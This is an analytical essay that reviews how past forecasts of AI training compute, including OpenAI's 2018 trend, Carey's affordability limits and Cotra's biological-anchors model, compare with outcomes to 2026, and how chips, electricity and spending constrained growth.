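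The survey's ten years end in 2028, but the outcome is already clear because the trend broke almost as soon as OpenAI published it. On that trend, the largest training run would have grown about 500-fold between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, but it only doubled. This one miss doesn't prove that the respondents' probability was unreasonable, since a 75% forecast will be wrong a quarter of the time. The arithmetic above is better evidence that it was unreasonable.

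### Carey was right about the limit, but nobody reached it

As Carey predicted, the trend ended within the private limit of 3.5 to 4.5 years, and well within the absolute limit of ten. Bergal was also right to expect a slowdown, although some of it had already happened by 2020.

But developers were not stopped by reaching $20 billion, because costs were still well below that. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the cost of the most advanced models in the hundreds of millions of dollars, with spending on large models growing 2.4-fold a year. A more recent Epoch AI estimate, updated in November 2026, is that the cost of training frontier language models has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Carey's calculation needed growth of between five- and eightfold. Few buyers could have increased their spending that quickly, even while the total was still affordable, because they needed time to raise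 the money, build the data centres and learn to run them, and a calculation based on the most anyone could pay leaves out that time.

The ceiling has also risen since Carey based it on a company's research budget, at a time when AI earned relatively little. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's records, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has cost about $35 billion. A data centre runs many jobs over several years, so this isn't the price of one experiment, but it shows that companies are now willing to invest more than Carey's limit in a single AI site.

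Thompson and colleagues gave no date, so their warning is hard to score precisely. If "rapidly" meant within a few years, the warning was wrong about cost, because developers have since trained models with about 3,000 times as much compute as GPT-3. They were right that continued progress would come with much more efficient methods, the kind of improvement covered by Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress. But developers used the efficiency gains to get more from larger training runs.

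Whether CSET was right about a slowdown depends on the growth rate used for comparison. CSET reported that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. OpenAI's figure for 2017 was already 300,000, so CSET was right that growth at OpenAI's rate had ended. But a 600,000-fold increase between 2012 and 2020 is an average doubling time of about 4.8 months. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (with a range of four to six), a doubling time of 5.2 months. Growth has therefore barely slowed from its 2012–2020 average. CSET's forecast that progress would require a partial turn away from "more compute" was wrong for the frontier, where developers have competed for chips more intensely than ever.

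### Why the doubling time was nearer six months

OpenAI's estimate was fairly accurate for the years it covered. A larger sample of models from the same years gives a doubling time of 3.7 months. Extending the sample to 93 models and to early 2022 raises the figure to 5.7 months. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) fitted a line to twelve models, from AlexNet to the frontier runs of 2026, and got 6.6 months, or growth of about 3.5-fold a year. These estimates differ because they cover different models and years, but all are longer than OpenAI's.

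The main reason is that the early growth included a change that could happen only once. In 2012 researchers trained networks on one or two graphics chips because they had little software for dividing the work among more, even though computer centres had thousands of processors. OpenAI's account describes results that used 1 to 8 chips between 2012 and 2014, and 10 to 100 in the following two years. A laboratory could go from 2 chips to 800 by using hardware that a large company already had or could easily buy. Going from 800 to 320,000 is also a 400-fold increase, but the laboratory has to order the chips and find space for them.

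AlphaGo Zero then hid the slowdown in compute growth. The largest run in OpenAI's worked examples, which did not include AlphaGo Zero, was Google's 2016 translation system, at 79 petaflop/s-days. A year later, AlphaGo Zero used more than 20 times as much compute because DeepMind was willing to spend an exceptional amount on Go. The chart's highest points therefore came at its very end, which made the trend seem to be continuing. From Google's translation system to GPT-3, compute grew about 46-fold in 44 months, doubling every eight months.

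Someone could have noticed some of this in 2018. The chart listed few systems, and its description of the eras showed that chip counts had started very low. But it would have taken another year or two of data to tell whether AlphaGo Zero was an exception or typical of new systems.

Growth sped up again after GPT-3, when larger language models gave companies a reason to spend. GPT-4 was the first model to pass 10^25 operations, and xAI's Grok-3 became the first in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 in February 2025, almost two years later. On OpenAI's trend, each tenfold increase would have taken about a year.

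### How compute could matter while its trend failed

In its analysis, OpenAI said that more compute had been a key component of AI progress and seemed to lead predictably to better performance. It also suggested that compute might keep growing as fast as before. Forecasters who accepted the first claim often accepted the second, but the two are independent, because compute could be a powerful driver of progress even if its growth slowed.

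The evidence that compute drives AI progress became stronger just as the trend in compute growth was failing. Scaling laws showed that loss fell predictably as developers added compute, and GPT-3 showed that the lower loss came with new abilities. GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, but it was trained on general text instead of a board game. What developers train on therefore affects how much a given amount of compute achieves, which a chart that plots both systems on one trend line can't show.

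The size of the largest training run has also become a less complete measure of the compute that goes into AI. Developers also use chips for experiments before the final run and to answer users' questions after it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates the total compute that each of five leading developers uses for research, training and running models. Reasoning models improve when they use more compute to answer. Two companies could have training runs of the same size but very different amounts of useful compute.

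So neither the failure of Brockman's forecast nor the success of Carey's is evidence that compute was unimportant or would stop driving progress. In its policy advice, CSET mistakenly inferred from a slowdown in compute growth that compute would matter less. A slowdown caused by scarcity could make an additional chip more valuable.

### Whether progress slowed

Garfinkel's argument is the hardest to assess because it concerns what AI can do. His claim that returns are low fits the scaling laws well, but doubling training compute could still produce a valuable new ability even if it barely reduces the loss.

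The predicted slowdown in progress has not appeared. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) cites a study in which AI systems could complete well-specified programming tasks that take human experts 30 minutes about 80% of the time. The length of the tasks that systems can manage has been doubling about every seven months. Frontier models' scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index, above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

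These measures are of little use for judging progress between 2012 and 2018, when systems could do almost none of the tasks they are based on. Progress may therefore have been faster in those years by some other standard. But Garfinkel expected people to be underwhelmed, and on any ordinary reading that part of the prediction failed, because AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had left open.

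One reason is that growth in compute slowed much less than Garfinkel's readers might have feared. It fell from about 3.5 doublings a year to 2.3, not to the half a doubling a year of Moore's law. In the earlier example, this would reduce AI's gains from 18 points a year to about 12. Better algorithms and training methods could plausibly make up that difference, as Bergal had suggested. Garfinkel had also made an exception for major changes, and the huge rise in investment after ChatGPT was arguably one.

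For a few months, the slowdown seemed to have come. In late 2024, news reports said that developers were no longer getting good enough returns from scaling up pretraining, and in February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model that many people found disappointing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributed the pause partly to a shortage of chips and partly to cheaper ways of improving performance. Developers were getting more from training models to reason than from making them larger. On that account, growth slowed in one use of compute because developers had found a better use for it, and larger runs followed.

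Garfinkel was right on the narrower point that OpenAI's data alone were not a good reason to expect much more capable systems soon. Such systems did arrive, but expecting training compute to grow 11.5-fold a year was the wrong reason to predict them in 2018.

### The affordability argument today

Forecasters can now repeat Carey's calculation with better data, and the supply of chips is most likely to be the first limit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, for all purposes. A company could increase that share only seven- to tenfold before it was using every AI chip in existence, and in practice it would have to stop much sooner. After that, its compute could grow only as fast as the world's. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, half the growth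 rate of training compute.

Developers have also been training for longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. Training runs may reach their maximum length around 2027, because a run that takes too long ends up with outdated methods and chips. Developers could then use more chips at once or connect several sites. Like Carey's figures, these calculations give upper bounds on how long growth can last at its current rate, and do not show that it will last that long.

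### Carey's brain comparison

Carey also considered what would happen if the trend lasted long enough to pass some milestones. One was the compute needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years. The median published estimate for simulating a brain for one second was 10^18 operations. Over eighteen years, that comes to about 7 million petaflop/s-days, or 6 × 10^26 operations. Carey calculated that the trend would pass this milestone within about three and a half years.

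Grok 4 came close to this amount of compute in 2025, and GPT-6 Astra passed it in 2026, four or five years later than the trend implied. Carey had said that an AI with this much compute should be able to learn what an eighteen-year-old can, if it learned as efficiently as a person and had similar data and built-in knowledge. Today's models meet none of these conditions, since they need far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The estimates also ranged from 200 petaflop/s-days, which AlphaGo Zero had already passed, to 7 × 10^13, which Carey thought the trend could not reach before the money ran out.

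## The biological anchors forecast of 2020

Two years after Carey used the brain as a milestone on a trend line, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a forecast on the same comparison. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" AI system and when somebody could afford it. This was the fullest forecast of the period to treat compute as the bottleneck. Nearly every assumption in it is a number, so a scorer can check them one by one.

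Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It would make growth about ten times faster, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. She released the work as a draft and warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra 2020) that many inputs "aren't pinned down well".

### How much compute the system would need

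For her main estimates, Cotra multiplied three quantities:

training compute = F × H × D

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of its own experience. A human brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each firing about once a second, and Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that each firing is equivalent to 1 to 10 operations. That gives about 10^15 operations a second. Carey's figure of 10^18 was for simulating a brain, which is harder than matching what it does. Cotra set F ten times higher than the brain estimate, at 10^16, because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, she gave the example of cameras, which are bulkier and costlier than eyes and capture less detail.

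D is the number of data points the model needs, which grows with the model's number of parameters. Cotra expected about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. A commenter on her later update put the report's median for D at 22 trillion.

Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty was H, the horizon length, which is how long the model has to act before it gets feedback on whether it did well. A language model gets feedback after every word, while a program playing the video game StarCraft may get it only after ten minutes. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. With 22 trillion data points, a horizon of one minute gives about 1.3 × 10^31 operations, and one year gives about 7 × 10^36.

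Short, medium and long horizons made up three of her six "anchors". The others were:

- the operations a brain performs while a person grows up, about 10^24 (the lifetime anchor)
- the training of a model with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes (the genome anchor)
- the operations performed by the brains of all our ancestors since the first neurons (the evolution anchor)

Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them into one probability distribution. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight because neural networks had always needed much more experience than people to learn a task. She also gave less weight to the cheapest possibilities, reasoning that if a million dollars were enough to train transformative AI, somebody would probably have done it already.

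### One worked year

The system becomes affordable in the first year when one project could buy enough compute to build it. The compute a project could buy is the money it would spend multiplied by the number of operations per dollar. The compute it needs is the amount required with 2020 methods divided by the improvement in algorithms since then. The calculation for 2050 is roughly as follows.

1. **Spending.** The largest run costs $1 billion in 2025, and the cost doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of American GDP. If GDP grows 3% a year, that happens in the early 2040s, and the limit in 2050 is about $510 billion.
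2. **Price.** A dollar buys 4 × 10^17 operations in 2025. The price halves every 2.5 years, or ten times by 2050, so a dollar then buys about 4 × 10^20.
3. **Compute.** Multiplying the two gives about 2 × 10^32 operations.
4. **Algorithms.** Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. At 2.5 years there are twelve halvings after 2020, a 4,096-fold improvement. The run would therefore achieve what about 9 × 10^35 operations would have achieved in 2020.

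That is far more than the one-minute horizon requires but an eighth of what the one-year horizon requires. Cotra's full model put the probability that the compute would be affordable at about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Her overall median for transformative AI was 2050.

In August 2022 Cotra moved her forecast to 2040. Her main reason, given in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra 2022), was that a system would only need to automate most AI research, since the resulting systems could then automate the rest of science. She also thought such a system might not have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made short horizons more plausible. One commenter objected that the argument about automating AI research treated human labour as the bottleneck, when a lack of compute was already holding back many experiments.

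### The objection about algorithms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach in 2021. Scott Alexander describes the dispute in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander 2026), a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Yudkowsky thought the brain's computing power was a poor guide to when researchers would find the right algorithms. He expected some new paradigm to make the calculation obsolete, much as building an aeroplane went from impossible in 1900 to possible in 1920, a change that no steady rate of improvement would have predicted.

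Cotra had already addressed this fault in the AXRP interview, where she agreed that older forecasts had it. Ray Kurzweil and others had expected human-level AI roughly when a computer as powerful as the brain became cheap, and they had underestimated how much computation it would take to find the right program to run on it. Her report tried to estimate that amount, since training is a search for a program. At the high end, the evolution anchor allowed for repeating the whole evolutionary search that produced the brain. She used affordable compute only as a proxy for when such AI would arrive, which could be sooner by another route or later if data ran short. Her colleague Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defended the method as a way to set limits on the date.

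This is a good answer for anyone who thinks existing methods would work with enough compute, but it leaves open how soon somebody will find a better method. David Schneider-Joseph later noticed a more specific weakness, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422* (Alexander 2026). Cotra's adjustment for human inefficiency came mostly from comparisons such as solar panels with leaves and dialysis machines with kidneys. These comparisons would have given about the same answer in 2000 or 2040, but the model uses the result as the compute requirement for 2020 algorithms and discounts it for algorithmic progress from that year. Moving the starting date by 20 years changes the requirement by a factor of 256 if algorithmic progress halves it every 2.5 years, or by a factor of 3.5 billion if algorithms improve threefold a year.

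### The superforecasters' values

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with exceptionally good records in earlier forecasting contests. Three of the questions were close enough to the inputs of Cotra's model that Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put the answers into the model. Either 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of these questions.

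Their median answers moved the model's median from 2050 to about 2090. Most of the change came from their expectations that spending on the largest training run would double only every 8.4 years and that the price of computing would halve every 4.1 years. Many had estimated the cost of the largest run at the time and multiplied it by a modest factor, whereas Cotra had asked how much a company would pay for a transformative system and worked backwards.

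The superforecasters did not accept the rest of the model either. With their inputs, the model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when the organizers asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75%.

### How the inputs compare with 2026

The table compares both forecasts with the training-run figures given earlier. The bottom row shows each forecast's spending multiplied by its operations per dollar, carried forward to 2026.

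| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 4 × 10^17 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 | About 10^18 in 2025, if Grok 4 cost $500 million |
| Time for the price to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | About 2 years |
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Time for that cost to double | 2 years, from 2025 | 8.4 years | About 7 months since 2020 |
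| Time for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | About 8 months |
| Largest run in 2026, in operations | 7.5 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | Nearly 10^27 |

Cotra was somewhat too pessimistic about the price of computing. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year and its cost 3.5-fold, which implies that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year and the price halves about every two years. In 2022 she raised her figure for 2025 almost tenfold, to 3.8 × 10^18 operations per dollar, because newer chips were two to three times better than the one she had used, large companies paid two to three times less than the rental price, and developers were getting more useful work out of each chip. The revised figure looks too high for Grok 4, which would have cost only $130 million at that price. But Hadshar reported that by one Epoch AI estimate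 from 2023, computing was already cheaper than either Cotra or the superforecasters expected for the middle of the decade, so the answer evidently depends on what one counts as the price.

Cotra's spending forecast of $1 billion in 2025 was probably too high by a factor of about two. The superforecasters' $35 million was much further off, since Epoch AI estimates that somebody had already spent more than that by 2023. They missed by more even though they made their forecast two years after Cotra and for an earlier date. It is too soon to judge Cotra's doubling time for spending, which applies from 2025.

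Cotra's errors on price and spending nearly cancelled out. Her two forecasts together imply a training run of 4 × 10^26 operations in 2025, and Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26. Her forecast for 2026 is within about a third of the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra, while the superforecasters' forecast is 25 times too low. Hers was an excellent forecast at a time when others expected the 2018 trend either to continue for ten years or to stop.

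Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates for language models, which put the time for the compute needed to halve at six to eight months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the compute needed for a given capability falls several times a year, and possibly tenfold or more. Over six years, halving every 2.5 years gives a fivefold improvement, while halving every eight months gives about a 500-fold improvement. The superforecasters were closer, but their question was about image recognition, where Cotra also expected faster progress than on a transformative task.

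### What can be tested about the requirement

GPT-4 passed the lifetime anchor's 10^24 operations in 2023, and GPT-6 Astra used about a thousand times as much. The economy is not doubling every two and a half years, so Cotra was right to give that anchor little weight.

The other anchors remain untested. If algorithms have become 500 times more efficient since 2020, GPT-6 Astra's training run was equivalent to about 5 × 10^29 operations at 2020 efficiency. That is a twentieth of 10^31, the low end of Cotra's neural network estimates. At recent growth rates, developers could reach 10^31 within about a year and a half. The conversion to 2020 efficiency assumes that gains measured on language benchmarks carry over to a transformative task, which Cotra doubted.

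Cotra's horizon is the time between pieces of feedback in training, which is different from how long a person needs to do a task. Alexander argues that the shortest horizons are ruled out because AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds and are moving through those that take hours, but this evidence is about the length of tasks. Language models get most of their feedback one token at a time in pretraining, with some reinforcement learning on longer tasks, yet they can do programming tasks that take people hours. This is indirect evidence about horizons, and if anything it makes the anchors that require less compute more plausible.

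### Which parameter did the damage

Nobody can score the median forecast yet, because 2050 is far off and transformative AI has not arrived. Alexander bases his argument that the forecast was about twenty years too late on current expectations of when it will arrive, which he puts between the late 2020s and the 2040s. He draws on *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), in which John Crox put newer data into Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model.

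The comparison uses effective compute, the amount of compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year and that it has grown 10.7-fold. (Crox's own summary gives a wider gap, about 2.5-fold expected against 12-fold actual.) Algorithmic efficiency grew threefold a year instead of the expected 1.3-fold. Measured in doublings, this faster algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the gap, and faster growth in compute for the rest.

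To show how much this affects the date, the table gives the year in which a project could afford the equivalent of the same 9 × 10^35 operations, with Cotra's other assumptions unchanged.

| Change to the assumptions | Year |
|---|---|
| None | 2050 |
| Compute grows 3.6-fold a year until spending reaches its limit | 2050 |
| Algorithms halve the compute needed every 16 months | 2041 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year | 2034 |
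| Algorithms improve threefold a year and compute grows 3.6-fold | 2032 |

Faster growth in compute does not change the forecast date by itself, because spending reaches 1% of GDP before 2050 anyway. Faster algorithms make the date 16 years earlier.

### Whether she could have known

The 16 months in the table come from Hernandez and Brown's measurement on image recognition, which was Cotra's main source. She used a longer time because researchers could aim directly at a benchmark like that but not at a transformative task, which might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. If she had used the measured rate, the worked date would have been 2041, so her adjustment caused a little over half of the 16-year error.

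Her reasons were sensible, but there was evidence on the other side. As a commenter on her 2022 update pointed out, Hernandez and Brown had also found faster improvement in some transformers and game-playing systems. The transformer's roughly fiftyfold saving on translation had also been published by then. Under Muehlhauser's test of what a forecaster could have found out at the time, she could be expected to give a wide range that included halving times of under a year, but not a central estimate of eight months, since the large studies of language models came later.

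Cotra acknowledged that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. The blogger nostalgebraist objected that she had spent her time on the wrong things and that the forecast relied on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that progress would be faster and that the model was overconfident because it used single values for its growth rates. A range for the rate of algorithmic progress would have shown how much the forecast date depended on it and given early dates more probability. The model gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as the median of a typical forecast today.

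### Whether the structure failed too

Alexander thinks the structure held up and one bad number spoiled the result. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) disagrees. It argues that combining rough guesses works if each is off by about a factor of two, because the errors partly cancel. Five such guesses multiplied together are typically off by a factor of 4.6. But if one guess has no connection to reality, neither does the answer. The essay's main example is the evolution anchor, more than 90% of which is computation by nematode worms.

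Alexander replies in advance that the extreme anchors cancel out, since keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the estimates. The essay compares this to an economist whose growth forecast averages in the Second Coming at one extreme and gifts from aliens at the other. One should doubt such an economist even if the average looks reasonable. The cancelling also keeps only the median stable. Cotra told AXRP that weighting all the anchors equally would make little difference to the chance of transformative AI within 30 years but would considerably change the chance within five or ten. This matters because Open Philanthropy was most interested in the early dates.

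The essay also argues that Yudkowsky's new paradigm has in effect arrived. GPT-5 used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Much of the progress came from letting models compute for longer when they answer, which Cotra's model doesn't include. But this looks more like an addition to deep learning than a replacement for it, and training runs have kept growing. Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was probably too late, but so far not for the reason he emphasized.

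A clearer structural fault appeared in 2022. Cotra had set the size of the model by comparison with the brain, then estimated how much data a model of that size needed. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, it would need 6 × 10^15 data points, about 270 times as many as before. A discovery that let developers get better results from the same compute therefore made her system appear to need more compute. Commenters on her update rightly found this absurd, because developers don't have to build a model the size of a brain.

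Data could also become the bottleneck, since 6 × 10^15 tokens is about 15 times what Villalobos and colleagues estimated the public web could supply. A reviewer of the draft report argued that one could handle this within the framework by replacing the compute trend with a data trend. The arithmetic works, but the forecast would then depend on a trend that nobody had measured.

The part that predicts how much effective compute people will have is sound, and would have done very well with better numbers, but the model's estimate of how much a transformative system requires is untested and still mostly guesswork. With Epoch AI's growth rates, Davidson's version gives a date of 2030, which still depends on that estimate. The date is close to what some other forecasters expect. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two of them give medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for AI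 that automates coding, an easier milestone. Cotra has kept publishing forecasts and scoring them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026), she wrote that her January predictions about software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

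## Chips, electricity and money as limits

An AI developer needs particular chips, a building to put them in, electricity at that site, and investors or lenders who will pay long before they see a return. Carey, Cotra and most other forecasters of the period instead treated compute as a single quantity with a price, so that anyone who could pay for 10^28 operations could have them.

### From a chip to a working data centre

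Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips and mostly hire the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make the processors. Memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to each processor fast enough to keep it busy. TSMC then joins the processor and memory into one unit, a step called advanced packaging. The buyer installs thousands of these units in a data centre with cooling and networking, which a utility has to connect to the grid.

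Chips and electricity are nearly perfect complements, so the scarcer one limits how much computing a company can do. Suppose a company buys a million of Nvidia's H100 chips. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI estimated that each H100 needs 1,700 watts, including cooling and supporting hardware, so the company needs 1.7 gigawatts (GW). If its grid connection supplies only 1.2 GW, it can run about 706,000 chips. The other 294,000, which cost nearly $9 billion at $30,000 each, sit idle, and buying more would not increase its computing capacity. Replacing the chips with more efficient ones would, but that takes time and money.

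Relieving one shortage tends to expose another. In a teaching model from a Stanford University course, students can change how fast each input grows. If chip production grows by 80% a year or more, energy becomes the bottleneck. The course describes this as roughly what happened in 2025 and 2026. If energy supply grows by 50% a year, the bottleneck moves to memory.

### Hwang's account of the supply chain

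A few people at the time did examine what determined the price of compute. Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, complained that most writers on AI mentioned computing power only to say how much of it there was. Hwang traced where the chips came from. Nvidia had 73% of the market for graphics chips but owned no factories. TSMC had 59% of the market for making other companies' chips, and a single advanced factory could cost $20 billion.

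Hwang therefore predicted that international rivalry over AI would largely be over the chip supply chain. He expected governments to struggle to control research, software or specialists, because researchers published openly and more people were learning the methods every year. Chips were much easier to control because a handful of companies made them in large, fixed factories. The prediction held, as the United States restricted chip exports to China four years later and Taiwan's factories are as important as he said.

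Hwang was less accurate about where AI would run. Hwang correctly expected training to stay in a few large data centres, but also expected specialized chips, which were faster and used less energy, to move much of the everyday use of trained models onto phones, cars and other devices. The most capable models turned out to be far too large for such devices, and companies mostly run them in data centres. Specialized chips have succeeded largely in those data centres too. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the TPUs that Google uses, which together have as much computing power as 2 million H100s.

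Hwang also thought of electricity mainly as a problem for small devices, and wrote that energy use might not matter while a system was training in a data centre. That was reasonable when training took eight chips and a few days. Hwang mentioned packaging only as one of the steps in making a chip, and did not suggest that it might run short.

### Early warnings about energy

The best-known estimates of AI's energy use came from Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. They measured how much power the hardware drew, multiplied by the training time, and added 58% for cooling and other overheads. The larger transformer from *Attention Is All You Need* ran for 84 hours on eight chips that drew about 1,515 watts in all:

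energy = 1.58 × 1,515 × 84 / 1,000 = 201 kilowatt-hours

At the American average of 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, that comes to 192 pounds, about a tenth of one passenger's share of the emissions from a flight between New York and San Francisco.

Newspapers repeated the figure of 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide, as much as five cars emit in their lifetimes. Strubell and colleagues had estimated this for an automated search through many possible transformer designs, assuming the search ran on ordinary graphics chips. They also estimated that renting Google's specialized chips for the same search would have cost about a twentieth as much as renting graphics chips.

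Strubell and colleagues also examined the records of one of their own projects, which took 4,789 training jobs over six months. Renting the computers would have cost between $103,000 and $350,000, while the electricity cost about $9,870. They concluded that universities needed shared computing centres, because researchers with good ideas could not afford to test them. Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues shared this concern in *Green AI* (2019) and wanted researchers to publish the "price tag" of each model. Both papers accurately described a local constraint. Neither predicted that industry would run short of electricity, and a bill of $9,870 gave little reason to expect it.

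In *The A.I. Paradox*, slides for a July 2019 talk, Gary Dickerson, the head of Applied Materials, warned that energy "could become a key constraint" on AI and that AI data centres could use more than 10% of the world's electricity by 2025 (Dickerson, 2019). Applied Materials told MIT Technology Review that this was a worst case, which assumed no new kinds of hardware. The company stood to gain from demand for such hardware because it sells the machines that chip factories use. Anders Andrae of Huawei gave a similar figure for data centres of all kinds, but Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, expected their consumption to stay roughly flat for a few years because they were becoming more efficient.

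The first forecast is too vague to score because Dickerson said only that it "could" happen. Bloomberg's *Chip Industry Sees Danger of AI in Explosion of Electricity Use* reported a later, firmer forecast from Applied Materials that data centres were on course to use 15% of the world's electricity by 2025. That was about ten times too high. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to a figure in *AI Chokepoints*. Koomey's forecast was much closer for the world as a whole, although data-centre capacity in North America roughly doubled between 2019 and 2023.

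According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Running Out Of Energy?*, two American chip-industry bodies looked even further ahead and calculated that by 2040 computing would need more energy than the world produces, unless chips became much more efficient.

All these forecasts compared AI's demand for electricity with the world's supply. Dickerson was right that energy would become a constraint, but the shortage was local. A developer needs hundreds of megawatts at one site by a certain date, and can fail to get them even in a country with plenty of power stations.

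### What ran short from 2023 to 2026

The first shortage was of finished chips. Nvidia reportedly shipped 3.76 million data-centre graphics chips in 2023, up from 2.64 million in 2022, and still could not meet demand. TSMC had plenty of capacity to make the processors themselves, but packaging them limited supply. Epoch AI calculated that the 2 million H100s expected in 2024 would use only about 5% of the relevant production lines' capacity. TSMC could package 14,000 to 15,000 wafers a month in December 2023 and planned to reach 33,000 to 35,000 a month by December 2024, but the work needed specially trained staff and complex equipment from many suppliers.

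Memory was the other constraint. By 2024, manufacturers had sold nearly all the high-bandwidth memory they could make until 2026. They were increasing output two- to threefold that year, largely by converting capacity that had made ordinary memory. AI developers were therefore competing with phone and computer makers, and such competition raises memory prices for everyone.

As chip supply improved, power and construction became harder to arrange. A company can build a gas or solar plant in under two years, but new American power projects were waiting an average of five years to connect to the grid. A transformer could take two years to arrive, and a transmission line about ten years to complete. Money doesn't shorten these waits by much. Epoch AI estimated that if developers paid for all the power stations they needed, it would add only about 40% to their chip costs in 2030.

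Larger sites also take longer to build. xAI finished Colossus, which held over 100,000 H100s and needed about 300 megawatts, in 122 days. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes that as exceptional and gives one to two years as typical. Meta's Hyperion site, at over 1.5 gigawatts, was expected to take four to five years. The developer of such a large site has to commit the money without knowing which chips or training methods will be in use when it opens.

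Local opposition has become another obstacle. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted against Project Blue, a large data-centre development, after residents objected to the water and electricity it would use. Local votes elsewhere in the United States went against data centres in November 2026. So far the effect has been local, since a company that loses a vote in one town can build in another. These votes could slow AI progress if enough places with spare power refuse data centres.

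### How spending passed the old ceilings

Forecasters had worried most about money, but it has limited AI progress less than the other constraints have. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Morales (2026), in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, put the amount expected in 2026 at about $745 billion. In October, Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, reported Bloomberg's count of what those four companies and Oracle had promised to spend in future years.

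The Chinese technology site IT之家 breaks that total down into $1.3 trillion of leases and $1.9 trillion of other purchases. Alphabet's share was over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta's was over $800 billion, almost half of it for data-centre leases that had not yet begun, some of which run for 30 years. The total includes items unrelated to AI, such as Meta's consumer gadgets and Amazon's content licences, and it leaves out existing leases and debts.

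Carey had derived the $20 billion cap on private spending from companies' research budgets. Those budgets are a sensible limit for something that earns nothing, since the company has to fund it from other profits, but they are the wrong limit for equipment that customers pay to use.

If a chip costs $30,000 and earns $2 an hour for 80% of the year, it brings in about $14,000 a year. Electricity at 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $1,300 a year, so the chip pays for itself in under two and a half years, not counting the building and staff. As long as these figures hold, a company can profitably buy as many chips as it can find customers for, and it can borrow to do so.

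Selling access to models also lowers the cost of each training run, because the company can use the same site to serve customers when it isn't training. If a run occupies a $35 billion site for three months of the site's five-year life, its share of the cost is about $1.75 billion. A laboratory that only did research would have to justify the whole $35 billion through its experiments alone.

The warnings about cost had left out how much customers would pay for better AI. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson and colleagues found that the compute used for image recognition had risen with about the ninth power of performance, so halving the error would take about 500 times as much compute. Spending could still grow rapidly if customers would pay enough for the improvement. Few people in 2018 or 2020 could have known that they would, since there was no product like ChatGPT,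 but a forecaster could have said that the limit on spending depended on what customers would pay.

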